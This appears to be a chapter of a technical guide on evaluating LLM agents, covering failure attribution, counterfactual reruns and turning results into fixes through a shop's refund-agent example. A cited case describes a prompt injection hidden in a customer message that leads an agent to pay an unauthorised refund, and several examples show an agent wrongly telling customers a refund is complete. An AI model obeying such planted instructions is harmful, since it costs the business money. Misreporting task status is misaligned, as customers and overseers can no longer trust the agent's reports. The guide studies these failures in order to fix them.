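| Recall of relevant passages | Yes, with a list of the relevant ones | Only on runs that people label |
| No withdrawn policy among the results | Yes | Yes, before the agent acts |
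| Claims supported by evidence | Yes | Yes, before or after the reply goes out |
| Plan quality and adherence | Yes | Yes, usually with a judge after the run |
| Choice of tool | Yes, if the right tool is known | With a judge |
| Arguments match the records, and calls come in a valid order | Yes | Yes, before the payment |
| Reaction to a planted tool error or a changed policy | Yes | No |
| Case note agrees with the payment record | Yes | Yes |
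| Case note is still current | Yes, with planted news | Only if a newer record contradicts it |
| The right artifacts were revised after a change | Yes, with a known correct set | Only warning signs, such as two active versions |

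## Finding the step that caused a failure

A failed run often contains several wrong steps, and step scores don't show which one made the run fail. *Failure attribution* is the search for the step or component whose error caused the failure. If developers fix a harmless error instead, the same failure will come back.

### Three errors in one refund run

Suppose the agent handles the kettle request on day 38 and wrongly refuses the refund.

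| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | The case note lists the item as a toaster |
| 2. Look up order 4417 | The order shows a kettle, and the agent corrects the note |
| 3. Search for the policy | The search returns the withdrawn 30-day policy |
| 4. Write a plan | Check eligibility, then refund or refuse |
| 5. Call the eligibility check | The agent passes the old policy's version number, and the tool returns an error |
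| 6. Reply | The agent refuses, because 38 days is more than 30 |

The first error of any kind is the toaster in step 1, which did no harm. The first *visible* error, meaning one that produces an error message or fails a check, is in step 5. The *decisive error*, meaning the one whose correction would have made the run succeed, is the old policy in step 3. With the 45-day policy, the agent would have had the right version number and no reason to refuse.

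Someone who starts from the error message might change the tool to accept old version numbers, but the agent would still refuse valid claims. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a case that could lead to a similar mistake. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. The payment call causes the harm, but the agent made its error earlier, when it decided to pay.

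Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(t) be the same run with a correct action at step t. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The definition's weakness is that it also allows the actions after step t to be corrected. Read literally, this makes the toaster error in step 1 decisive, since correcting that step and everything after it produces a good run. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) instead looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. The agent recovered from the toaster error in step 2, so this rule picks the old policy.

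Both definitions treat a run as if it could continue in only one way, but an agent may act differently each time. A practical test is to correct the step, let the agent choose its later actions, and see whether the success rate rises greatly.

### Asking a judge to find the step

The cheapest method is to give an LLM judge the whole trace and ask it to name the step that caused the failure. The trace includes the end of the run, so the judge can connect the refusal to the old policy. But the judge has to pick one step out of a long text, and the error message in step 5 may lead it to pick the wrong one.

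A judge can also read the trace one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it finds. This lets it examine each step more closely, but it stops before it can see whether the agent recovers. In the refund run, a careful judge would stop at the step involving the toaster.

Halving is a compromise in which the judge decides whether the mistake lies in the first or second half of the trace, then repeats the question on that half until one step remains. A 32-step trace takes five decisions, and after one wrong decision the judge can no longer find the mistake. If each decision is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 33% of the time.

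Zhang and colleagues tested all three methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. For 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a separate team of agents for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs, some as long as 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a system built by hand. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. The labelling took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

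*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) repeats two of the methods with a newer model and adds a new method. The table shows how often each judge named the exact step when it wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

| Judge | Short runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole trace (2025) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
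| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, halving (2025) | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole trace (2026) | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step (2026) | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph (2026) | 55.2% | 29.3% |

In 2025, every GPT-4o judge did worse than random guessing on the short runs. Papers still quote 14% as the accuracy of such judges. That figure was the step-by-step judge's average over both parts of the dataset, with and without the correct answer, and it is well out of date. A newer model with an equally simple method identifies the right step more than three times as often on short runs and about six times as often on Magentic-One runs. Models released since August 2026 may do better still.

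The *influence graph* adds a smaller gain. One model groups the steps into actions, records what each action received and produced, and links two actions if the later one reused something from the earlier one and what it reused contributed to the failure. A second model starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm the link in the original trace. In the refund run, it would follow the links from the refusal back to the old policy.

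The extra structure helps weaker models most. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 20.6% to 48.4% on the short runs, but Opus 5's by only 2.4 points.

These scores are imprecise because there are so few runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the influence graph is 46% to 64% on short runs and 19% to 42% on Magentic-One runs, where two earlier methods had the same score. The step it picked was within three steps of the labelled one in 84% of the short runs, but three steps is a wide margin in a run of ten steps or fewer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports higher step accuracy than the methods it compared on both parts of the dataset, though identifying the step remained much harder than identifying the agent.

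### AgentRx and TRAIL

AgentRx, which LiteTrajEval was compared against, gives the judge a list of constraint violations along with the trace. It writes the constraints from the tool definitions, any written policy and the run so far, then checks each step against them. In one retail run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's output and got a different number. The judge picks the first violation that explains the failure.

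Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs to test it, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | Plain judge | Best AgentRx variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail tasks | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Nine sets from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

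The abstract reports an average improvement of 75% in locating the step, relative to an adapted version of the Who&When method. The gains over a plain GPT-5 judge are between 2 and 13 points, and the largest gain is five more runs out of 39. These gains are slightly overstated because the last column takes the best of several variants for each row. On the cloud incidents, the best variant used only a checklist of failure types, not violations. The cheaper form of AgentRx cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge.

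Violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, but it had not. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked an action. AgentRx's evidence highlighted the block, so the judge attributed the failure to the filter.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which the judge has to list every error in a trace, with its location and type, whether or not it caused a failure. The benchmark has 841 labelled errors in 148 traces from research and programming agents. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both location and type right for 18.3% of errors on the research traces and 5.0% on the programming traces. For location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. The programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process. These results date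 from spring 2025. They can't be compared with the Who&When scores, because a judge that finds many errors may still fail to identify the decisive one.

A current judge identifies the exact step that caused the failure in about half of short failed runs and roughly a third of long ones. That is good enough to produce a short list of suspect steps, which the team can test by rerunning the agent.

### Rerunning the agent with one step corrected

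In a *counterfactual rerun*, an evaluator restores the state of a failed run at a chosen point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. The shop can do this with a test copy of its database and the clock set to day 38, as in a replay of live traffic.

Suppose the shop restarts the failed refund run 30 times, each time just after the search in step 3. It changes nothing in the first ten reruns. In the next ten, it replaces the 30-day policy with the 45-day one. In the last ten, it keeps the 30-day policy but has software put the right version number into the eligibility call.

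| Correction | Successful reruns | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Retrieved policy | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Tool call | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |

The two successes without a correction are plausible because the agent sometimes searches again after the error message and finds the current policy. The uncorrected group is necessary because, without it, someone who corrected the tool call and saw four successes might credit the correction with all four.

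Ten reruns per group are enough to show that the retrieved policy matters. If correcting it made no difference, a gap as large as nine against two would occur only about 0.5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Ten are too few to show whether the tool call matters, since a gap as large as four against two would occur 63% of the time by chance. Correcting the tool call may do nothing, or it may help in the runs where the agent follows the tool's "eligible" result over the old policy in its context. To detect a rise from 20% to 40% reliably, the shop would need about 80 reruns in each group. Even a gap as large as the one between the two corrections, nine against four, would occur 6% of the time by chance.

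Testing many steps makes false findings likely. If the agent succeeds in 20% of reruns whatever the shop does, a useless correction will produce at least five successes in ten reruns about 3% of the time. If the shop tests one useless correction at each of 30 steps, the chance that at least one does this well is 63%. The shop should therefore test a few suspects from the judge's list and repeat any surprising result with fresh reruns.

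The reruns also cover only this one request, so they don't show how often old policies cause failures in other refund requests. Nor do they show that repairing the search index would work as well as inserting a passage by hand. Editing the passage could also affect the agent regardless of what was corrected. To check this, the shop can insert a reworded passage that still gives the 30-day limit. If the success rate stays at about two in ten, the content of the correction made the difference.

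*DoVer* (2025) automates this kind of test for teams of agents by editing the coordinating agent's messages and rerunning the task. It needs detailed logs and saved states to restart from. Because it edits only messages, it can't repair a failure caused by a missing tool.

When nobody knows the correct action, Shah's method lets the agent choose again at a step and measures how often the run still fails. Every later step also runs again, which can make a harmless step look like the cause. If the agent rereads the request in step 1, it will also search again in step 3 and may find the right policy this time. The success rate then rises even though the toaster did not cause the failure. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. With few reruns, however, a real but modest effect at a late step may be missed, and the rule will then blame an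 earlier step. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

### Failures with two causes

Some failures occur only when two errors combine. Suppose the eligibility tool returns $84 for the $48 kettle, and the agent pays without comparing the amount with the order. Correcting either error prevents the overpayment. An evaluator who picks the earliest decisive error would attribute the failure to the tool, but fixing only the tool would leave the agent paying amounts without checking them.

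Shah divides the blame with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S stay as they were and all other steps run again. For two steps A and B, the share of A is

½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)].

Suppose each error recurs in 30% of reruns, independently of the other. The overpayment then occurs in 100% of runs if both errors stay, in 30% if one stays, and in 9% if both steps run again. Rerunning A lowers the rate by 0.70 if B's error stays and by 0.21 if B also runs again, so A's share is ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.21 = 0.455. B has the same share, and the two add up to 0.91, the difference between 100% and 9%. Counting only the case where the other error stays would give each step 0.70, and the total of 1.40 would be too high. On an artificial case with a total of 0.91, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

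The cost grows quickly with the number of steps, and 30 steps have more than a billion combinations. Shah's software samples the combinations instead of running them all, but is still too expensive for routine use. For a run with two or three suspect steps, the shop can correct each one alone and then all of them together.

### Recovery and disagreement

Long runs contain many errors that agents recover from. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs, nearly seven per run. In one run, the Who&When label attributes the failure to a step where an agent couldn't get what it needed by browsing the web. The coordinating agent recovered by switching to an agent that reads files, and Barke and colleagues place the decisive error later, where an agent made up a file path. A judge that chose this later step would be marked wrong on Who&When.

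Experts disagree even more when they mark errors independently. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Experts can differ because they have different ideas of a good run. One may expect the agent to search the web first, while another accepts it starting with code.

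In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with one correct answer per run make judges look worse than they are. They are probably right about open-ended research tasks, but experts agree much more when they choose one critical step in a task with clear rules. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement among three annotators (kappa) was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 on 86 programming runs, which averaged 120 steps. Handling refunds under a written policy is closer to the customer-service runs.

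When experts disagree about which step caused a failure, a ranked list of likely steps is more useful than a single answer. A study by In and colleagues scored such lists from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the experts' votes. On the Magentic-One runs, lists that combined the outputs of three different models scored 0.48 to 0.50. The best single model scored 0.44 when queried three times, and a random list scored 0.13.

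Another way to avoid the disagreement is to plant the error. *AgenTracer* (2025) takes successful runs, corrupts one step and keeps the runs that then fail, so the decisive step is known from the start. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, applies the idea to 12,326 failures. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a run may fail for a reason unrelated to the corrupted step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even with planted errors, some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

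### Faults outside the agent

In the refund run, the decisive step is the search, but the agent may not be at fault. If a sensible query returns the withdrawn policy, the fault is in the search index, and rewording the agent's instructions won't remove it. Once developers know which step caused a failure, they still have to find out which component failed there.

Sometimes an agent fails even though none of its actions was wrong. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an instruction file that lists $50,000 as the limit for standard payment, although the current limit is $25,000. An agent that follows the file will process a $45,000 invoice without the purchasing department's review. A judge that sees only the agent's steps has to attribute the failure to one of them.

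Service faults are also easy to misclassify. They were the decisive failure in 14% of the cloud-incident runs that Barke and colleagues labelled. In one run, a database query failed because the service was unavailable. Most of AgentRx's checks concerned how the agent had written the query, which steered the judge towards the wrong type of failure.

A run marked as failed may have succeeded, as when a check rejected 96.12 because it required more decimal places. Before the shop looks for a decisive error, it should run the case's reference solution through the same environment and scorer. If the reference solution fails too, the test needs repair. If it passes, an intermittent fault is still possible, so the shop should also look for timeouts and crashes at the time of the run.

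### Failures before the tested ability comes into use

A failed test doesn't always show that the agent lacks the ability the test is named after. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from long security tasks. One task tested whether an agent could find a piece of information, do other work and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs, but in nine of the ten failures it never found the information, so those nine runs provide no evidence about its memory.

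To test this explanation, the researchers gave some runs a hint about which services to contact. Of these runs, 95% found the information, compared with 66% of runs given an uninformative message of the same length. Across all conditions, 98% of the runs that found the information went on to succeed.

The refused kettle claim has the same gap, because the agent never reached the payment step. The run is therefore no evidence that the agent would have filled in the payment call wrongly. To test whether it can fill in that call correctly, the shop has to start the agent from a state where the eligibility check has already passed.

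## Turning evaluation results into changes developers can make

Once the shop knows that an old policy caused the kettle refusal, someone has to remove the policy from the search index, check that the agent now pays the refund, and find out how many other customers the agent refused for the same reason. The evaluation report can make this work easier or much harder. Suppose this week's report on the refund agent gives only an average helpfulness score of 3.8, down from 4.0. Every reply may have become slightly worse, or one reply in twenty may have dropped from 5 to 1. Either change would lower the average by 0.2, and a developer can't tell from the score which one happened.

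### Six conditions for usable feedback

A developer can act on a report that meets six conditions. It names the failure someone observed, shows the evidence, lets the developer reproduce the failure, points to a component someone can change, gives the frequency and severity, and includes a test of the repair. For the refund agent, "helpfulness 3.8" might become:

| Condition | Report on the refund agent |
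|---|---|
| Observed failure | The agent refuses valid claims that arrive 31 to 45 days after delivery |
| Evidence | Nine traces in which the search returned the withdrawn 30-day policy and the reply quoted it |
| Reproduction | Restore order 4417 as it stood on day 38 and run the agent ten times. It refuses eight times |
| Component to change | The search index, which still contains the withdrawn page |
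| Frequency and severity | 9 of 200 random live runs (4.5%, 95% interval 2.4% to 8.3%), or about 225 customers a day. Each is denied money the shop owes, though staff can still pay it later |
| Test of the repair | In ten runs on day 38, the search never returns the old policy and the agent pays $48 to the gift card at least eight times. On day 46 it refuses. The rest of the suite gets no worse |

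The test requires eight successes in ten runs because the agent succeeded in only 90% of reruns even when an evaluator gave it the right policy. A repaired agent with that success rate will pass this part of the test 93% of the time, while an agent that still succeeds only 20% of the time will pass less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The most common mistake in reports is identifying the prompt as the thing to change, because it is the easiest to edit, instead of the component that caused the failure. Adding a line about the 45-day window to the prompt might fix the kettle case, but it would leave the old page in the index.

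Few reports meet all six conditions at first. A complaint usually describes the failure and includes some evidence, but meeting the remaining conditions takes investigation. If ten reruns don't reproduce the failure, the report should include that result and leave the responsible component unspecified.

### From traces to failure types

A team would find the nine refusals in the table through *error analysis*, in which people read traces, note what went wrong and sort the notes into types. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 live runs drawn at random from last week. For each failure she writes a short note, such as "refused on day 38, quoted 30 days" or "said refund complete, tool said processing". She writes the notes before she has a list of categories, because with a ready-made list she would tend to look for problems that someone already expected.

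Then she groups the notes. A useful rule is that two failures belong to the same type only if one repair would probably fix both. Eleven of the runs ended in a wrongful refusal. In nine of them, the search returned the withdrawn policy. In the other two, the agent had the right policy but counted the days from the order date instead of the delivery date. Cleaning the index would not fix the miscounted days, so the refusals form two types.

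| Failure type | Runs out of 200 | Cost of one failure | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the withdrawn policy | 9 | $20 | $900 |
| Agent counts days from the order date | 2 | $20 | $200 |
| Agent refunds $84 instead of $48 | 1 | $36 | $180 |
| Reply says "complete" while the refund is processing | 7 | $4 | $140 |
| Case note names the wrong payment method | 4 | $6 | $120 |
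| Cause unclear | 1 | | |

The costs are the shop's rough guesses and cover lost money, staff time and goodwill. The old policy ranks first by both count and cost. The premature "complete" message ranks second by count, but it costs less than two rarer failures. The overpayment's rank is very uncertain, since one case in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%, which would cost about $30 to $1,000 per 1,000 requests. Before ranking it, the shop should use code to compare every payment with its order, which takes almost no time and gives the actual rate. Some failures, such as sending money to a stranger's card, deserve repair whatever their average cost.

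The next step is to write a check for each important type of failure. For the old policy, code can look for a withdrawn version among the search results. For the "complete" message, the check must compare the tool's status with the meaning of the reply, which an LLM judge should probably do. The shop should build each check before making the repair so that it can compare the failure rates before and after the change.

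The fix may belong in the prompt, the data or ordinary software. Gupta and colleagues, who built Nubank's support agents, advise putting fixed sequences of lookups into a single tool so that the model can't call them in the wrong order. They also design every action tool so that a repeated call has no further effect, since a model may retry after a timeout. At the shop, this design would prevent double refunds more reliably than an instruction to be careful. To avoid premature confirmations, their agents follow a rule to confirm an outcome only after the tool reports explicit success.

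After the repair, the team reruns the suite, releases the new version, and watches the live rate of wrongful refusals. Reading another 200 runs would provide only weak evidence that the refusals have stopped. The code check covers all 5,000 requests a day, so it provides much stronger evidence by the next morning. The shop should also watch for the opposite error, refunds on claims made after day 45.

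### Nubank's two loops

Nubank's development process has a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, an offline evaluator flags a failure, such as the agent not verifying an address. The team finds the part of the prompt responsible, changes it and evaluates again. The slow loop starts from live results, such as persistently low satisfaction in one group of customers or more transfers to human staff after a product launch. These patterns take longer to appear and usually require larger changes, such as a new procedure or a redesigned tool.

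Gupta and colleagues split what the model reads into *instructions* on role and style, *routines* (step-by-step procedures), *macros* (reply templates), tool descriptions, and a *scratchpad* that records what the agent has learned in the conversation. Several of these parts have their own version numbers, and a version of the agent is a particular combination of the parts.

This makes it possible to find the faulty part by swapping one at a time. Suppose a new version of the refund agent has a new routine and a new reply template, and it starts telling customers too early that their refund is complete. The shop can run all four combinations on the same cases:

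| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| **Old routine** | 1 false message in 20 runs | 1 in 20 |
| **New routine** | 2 in 20 | 12 in 20 |

Each new part does little harm alone. The new routine requires the agent to confirm every refund in its reply, and the new template opens with "Your refund is complete". Changing either part would fix the problem. If the shop had saved both edits together in one long prompt, it would have had to separate them first.

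Separate versions also helped when Nubank moved the card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's details before answering even without an instruction to do so, but GPT-5 did so only when instructed. The team added one directive to the instructions and did not change the other parts.

Gupta and colleagues go further and say that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. This advice is risky because the model reads all the parts together, even though they have separate version numbers, and in the example above the fault appeared only when the parts were combined. Nubank itself runs the full suite before every model change.

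### Prompt improvements that made results worse

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, first published January 2026) gives direct evidence that a sensible-looking edit can help one task and damage another. It tested general additions to a prompt on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to extract data as JSON (a structured text format), answer questions from supplied sources with citations, and follow instructions about format or refusal. Code checked 30 cases of each kind. The table shows how many passed.

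| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full new system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| *Qwen, all 90 cases* | *50* | *48* | *65* | *69* |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
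| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| *Llama, all 90 cases* | *39* | *44* | *68* | *69* |

Adding generic rules cut Qwen's passes on cited answers from 26 to 9. Its total fell only from 50 to 48, because extraction gained 18 passes while instructions lost 3. A team that watched only the total would have missed the drop in cited answers. The guidance in the last column, which told the model to keep to each task's own format and sources, gave both models their best totals, but both still did worse on cited answers than with the original prompt.

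Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to put down to chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could be chance. The same generic rules may have helped Llama, which rose from 19 to 22. Both models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may well be less affected. Commey also generated many of the cases from templates and checked cited answers only for citation marks and expected words. The study shows that such regressions happen, but its results can't be used to estimate how often.

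The first version of the study had weaker evidence, since each result changed by only two cases. With Llama 3, the improved prompt lowered extraction from 20 of 20 passes to 18 and cited answers from 14 of 15 to 12, and raised instruction-following from 8 of 15 to 10. For extraction, the revised study found the opposite, a rise from 0 of 30 to 28. The most likely reason is its stricter check, which accepts only bare JSON. Under the original prompt, the models often wrapped the JSON in other text. Whether the new prompt helped or hurt extraction seems to have depended on the scorer.

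The shop should therefore run the whole suite after every prompt change, however local it looks, and report results by type of case.

### Failed live runs as regression tests

When monitoring reveals a new kind of failure, hamel.dev recommends adding representative examples to the test suite that runs on every code change. A live trace isn't ready to be added unchanged, because it contains a real person's details and refers to a database, a date and a set of policies that will have changed by the next test.

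The shop first removes the customer's name, address and card details, along with any passwords or access keys in the tool calls. It must keep the facts needed to judge the case. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on real financial cases, replaces identifying details but preserves the order of events, the arithmetic and the facts on which the decision depended. In the kettle case, the calendar dates can change, but the 38-day interval must stay the same. Nubank also limits who can open its evaluation data and for how long, and records access.

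The shop then restores the records and sets the clock, as it would for a replay. It also freezes the policy pages and the recorded answers of any outside service it can't copy. It must not put the policy page directly in the prompt, because the test is meant to check the agent's search. A person who has read the 45-day policy determines the expected result from it rather than from the agent's reply, which was wrong.

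A new regression test should fail on the version that produced the failure and pass after the repair. If the old version passes it ten times out of ten, the test probably leaves out whatever caused the problem.

One case is rarely enough, because an instruction to grant every refund for damaged goods would also make the kettle test pass. The day-46 claim guards against that. Commey calls similar cases with different answers *hard negatives* and gives the example of a customer who returns an item because she changed her mind and another whose item arrived damaged. Commey also suggests recording whether each case is invented, sampled from live use or taken from a failure. The shop needs that record because past failures are not a random sample of requests.

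### Evaluations written by agents

Writing checks takes time, so teams have begun to ask coding agents to do it. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, May 2026), from Amazon's cloud division, tested how well this works. The researchers gave Claude models the source code of 20 agents and asked for an evaluation of each, once with a general request and once with a specific one. An evaluation counted as working if it ran without errors the first time and produced meaningful results, so one that scored every run zero, for instance, did not count.

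| Method, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Worked the first time | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 7 of 40 | 694 |
| Coding agent, source code only | 24 of 40 | 1,068 |
| Coding agent, source code and traces | 14 of 40 | 844 |
| The same, with a plan first | 12 of 40 | 1,902 |
| EvalAgent | 26 of 40 | 289 |

*EvalAgent*, the team's own system, also plans first, but it has written instructions on how to design an evaluation, reusable code for reading traces, and current documentation for the software libraries it calls. Its success rate was 26, compared with 12 for the comparable method without this help. It succeeded in only two more cases than the agent that saw only source code. Zhou and colleagues argue that some of that agent's successes were not meaningful, because its evaluations ran on stand-in data rather than real agent behaviour.

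The faults they found are useful to anyone who reviews machine-written checks. One evaluation had a 1,031-line plan that specified expert review on a five-point scale, but its code only looked for keywords. Another scored travel plans by counting action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. A similar check on the refund agent might reward any reply that contains the word "refund".

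EvalAgent helped produce evaluations that run, and three experts preferred its work in 79.5% of comparisons with the plan-first method. However, the experiments only compared evaluations with each other and did not test whether the agents improved after developers read the results. A check that runs may also measure the wrong thing, so before relying on one, the shop should try it on agent runs that people have already labelled, including some with planted faults. The low success rates are probably out of date, because nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from the same missing function and newer models write better code.

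### Judge comments returned to the agent

FinEvo-Bench gives feedback directly to the agent instead of to a developer. Its 120 tasks cover 20 kinds of financial work, such as credit reviews and insurance claims, with six different cases of each. After each task, a judge scored the agent's report against an expert's rubric and explained where it had lost points. The agent turned these comments into notes or written procedures and kept them for later tasks. In a control condition, the same agent started every task with no stored notes.

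Deng and colleagues tested four kinds of agent software, all running the model Qwen3.7-Max. Scores are out of 100.

| Agent software | Notes erased | Notes kept | Gain | Comments compared with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 89.5 | +17.9 | +6.4 |
| Codex | 71.8 | 91.2 | +19.4 | +7.2 |
| Letta | 73.8 | 91.7 | +17.8 | +7.9 |
| GenericAgent | 74.0 | 83.3 | +9.3 | +4.0 |

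The last column is the most relevant for developers. In a separate comparison, the agent learned more from the judge's comments than from a complete model answer. A model answer shows one good report, but the agent still has to work out where its own fell short, whereas the comments named the faults. After one analysis of a company's accounts, the comments listed six faults, including a wrong profit margin and missing checks on unpaid invoices. The agent made nine edits to its procedure, including exact formulas and a test that the parts of a calculation add up to the total.

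These gains overstate how much the work improved, because the comments and scores came from the same rubric. The same rubric was also used for all six cases of a kind, so an agent could learn what earns points. The largest gains were in the quality of the written report, including its structure and coverage, which such comments can easily teach. The judge's scores were close to a financial expert's, but the expert used the same rubric. The control condition also removed all memory, so the gains combine the effects of the comments and of remembering earlier work.

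Claude Code's score rose from 71.6 to 86.7 when it received a fixed procedure based on the experts' workflow and no feedback. The best version with feedback reached 93.7, so the written procedure alone gave about two-thirds of the gain. This suggests that if the shop's refund rules are known only to its staff, they should be written down before the agent learns from comments. Letting a live agent rewrite its own procedures without review raises separate questions of control.

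### Microsoft's closed loop

Commercial products now connect many of these steps. Microsoft (2026) describes one such process in a November post about Foundry, its platform for building agents. A schedule or an alert starts each cycle, and the software reads recent quality scores, error rates and any newly approved models. Someone then has to rule out causes that a change to the agent can't fix, such as a failing service, a new type of request, or a changed judge, which can shift the scores even when the agent behaves as before.

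If a change to the agent could help, the software samples live traces into a dataset, removes private content and sends them to people to label. An optimizer proposes changes to the instructions, tool descriptions or model, and tests them on separate training and validation data. An engineer reviews the chosen candidate, which must also pass a regression suite that the optimizer hasn't used. The customer's team still does much of the hard work, because it has to supply the safe test environment, the reviewed labels and the release rule.

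The sampling step filters out repetitive messages to produce a varied dataset. This variety is useful in a test suite, but the filtering distorts how often each type of failure appears, so a team should count failures by type before sampling.

A second post, Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026), covers the problem that a failure from live use may not recur even if nobody changes the agent. Suppose the shop collects 100 wrongly refused claims, and the unchanged agent gets each one right 20% of the time. About 20 will succeed on a replay, and a careless team would credit them to its latest prompt. The product therefore runs the unchanged agent first and concentrates on failures that recur. One such run isn't enough, because about 16 of the 80 claims that fail again will succeed on the next attempt. The shop should pick its cases first, then run both the old and new versions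 afresh on all of them.

Microsoft also warns that these evaluations call the agent's real tools, so the shop needs a test copy of its payment system for them, as it does for a replay.

In both posts, a vendor describes how its product should work, which is not evidence of how much agents improve. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the component that finds recurring problems is generally available, while the optimizer is still in preview.

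### Criteria that change during the reading

People often discover what they want from an agent only by reading its output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after a study in which nine practitioners built automatic checks with the researchers' help. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, and they revised those criteria as they graded.

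The same could happen to the shop's reviewer. For the first 50 traces, she passes any reply that states the right amount. Then she reads several that never explain why the money went to a gift card, and she starts failing replies that lack the explanation. If 6% of replies lack it, the failure rate in the remaining 150 traces will be up to 6 percentage points higher, even though the agent hasn't changed.

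The new criterion is a good one, so she is right to change her mind, but she has to go back and apply it to the first 50 traces. Deng and colleagues dealt with drift before their experiments began. One expert drafted each rubric and a second applied it to all six cases, then they resolved any conflicts and finalized the text. A shop can't finalize its criteria in advance because customers keep sending requests no one foresaw. It can instead give the criteria a version number and, whenever they change, score a fixed set of old runs under both versions. The difference between the two scores shows how much of a change in the live rate comes from the criteria.

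### Overfitted suites and stale cases

A test suite becomes a less reliable measure of an agent when developers repeatedly use it to fix that agent. Suppose the refund agent passes each of 200 cases 90% of the time, and a developer tries 20 prompt edits that have no effect. The best of the 20 will score about 94% by luck. The developer keeps that edit, but the agent performs no better in live use.

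The usual protection is a second set of cases that no one uses to choose or design repairs. The shop might keep 100 such cases and run them once per release. If a developer reads the failures and fixes them, those cases belong in the ordinary suite, and the shop needs new ones to replace them. Variants of the same conversation must go into the same set, or the second set will contain near-copies of cases the developer has already seen. Commey also recommends testing reworded versions of existing cases. If the agent pays for a kettle that "arrived cracked" but not for one that "turned up with a split in it", the repair was too narrow.

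Cases also become outdated when a policy changes, as the kettle case did when the refund window grew from 30 days to 45. If the shop records which policy each case depends on, it can find the affected cases the same day. It is less clear when to delete a case that has passed for a year. A code check takes little work to keep and may still catch an old fault, so the best reason to remove one is that the feature it tests no longer exists.

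### Too many alerts

Monitoring can produce more findings than anyone can investigate. If the shop tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a given day, there will be at least one false alarm on 64% of days, and staff will soon stop looking. Requiring a measure to be bad two days in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every 20 days, but delays the response to a real fault by a day. In the case of the old policy, that delay means another 225 customers are refused.

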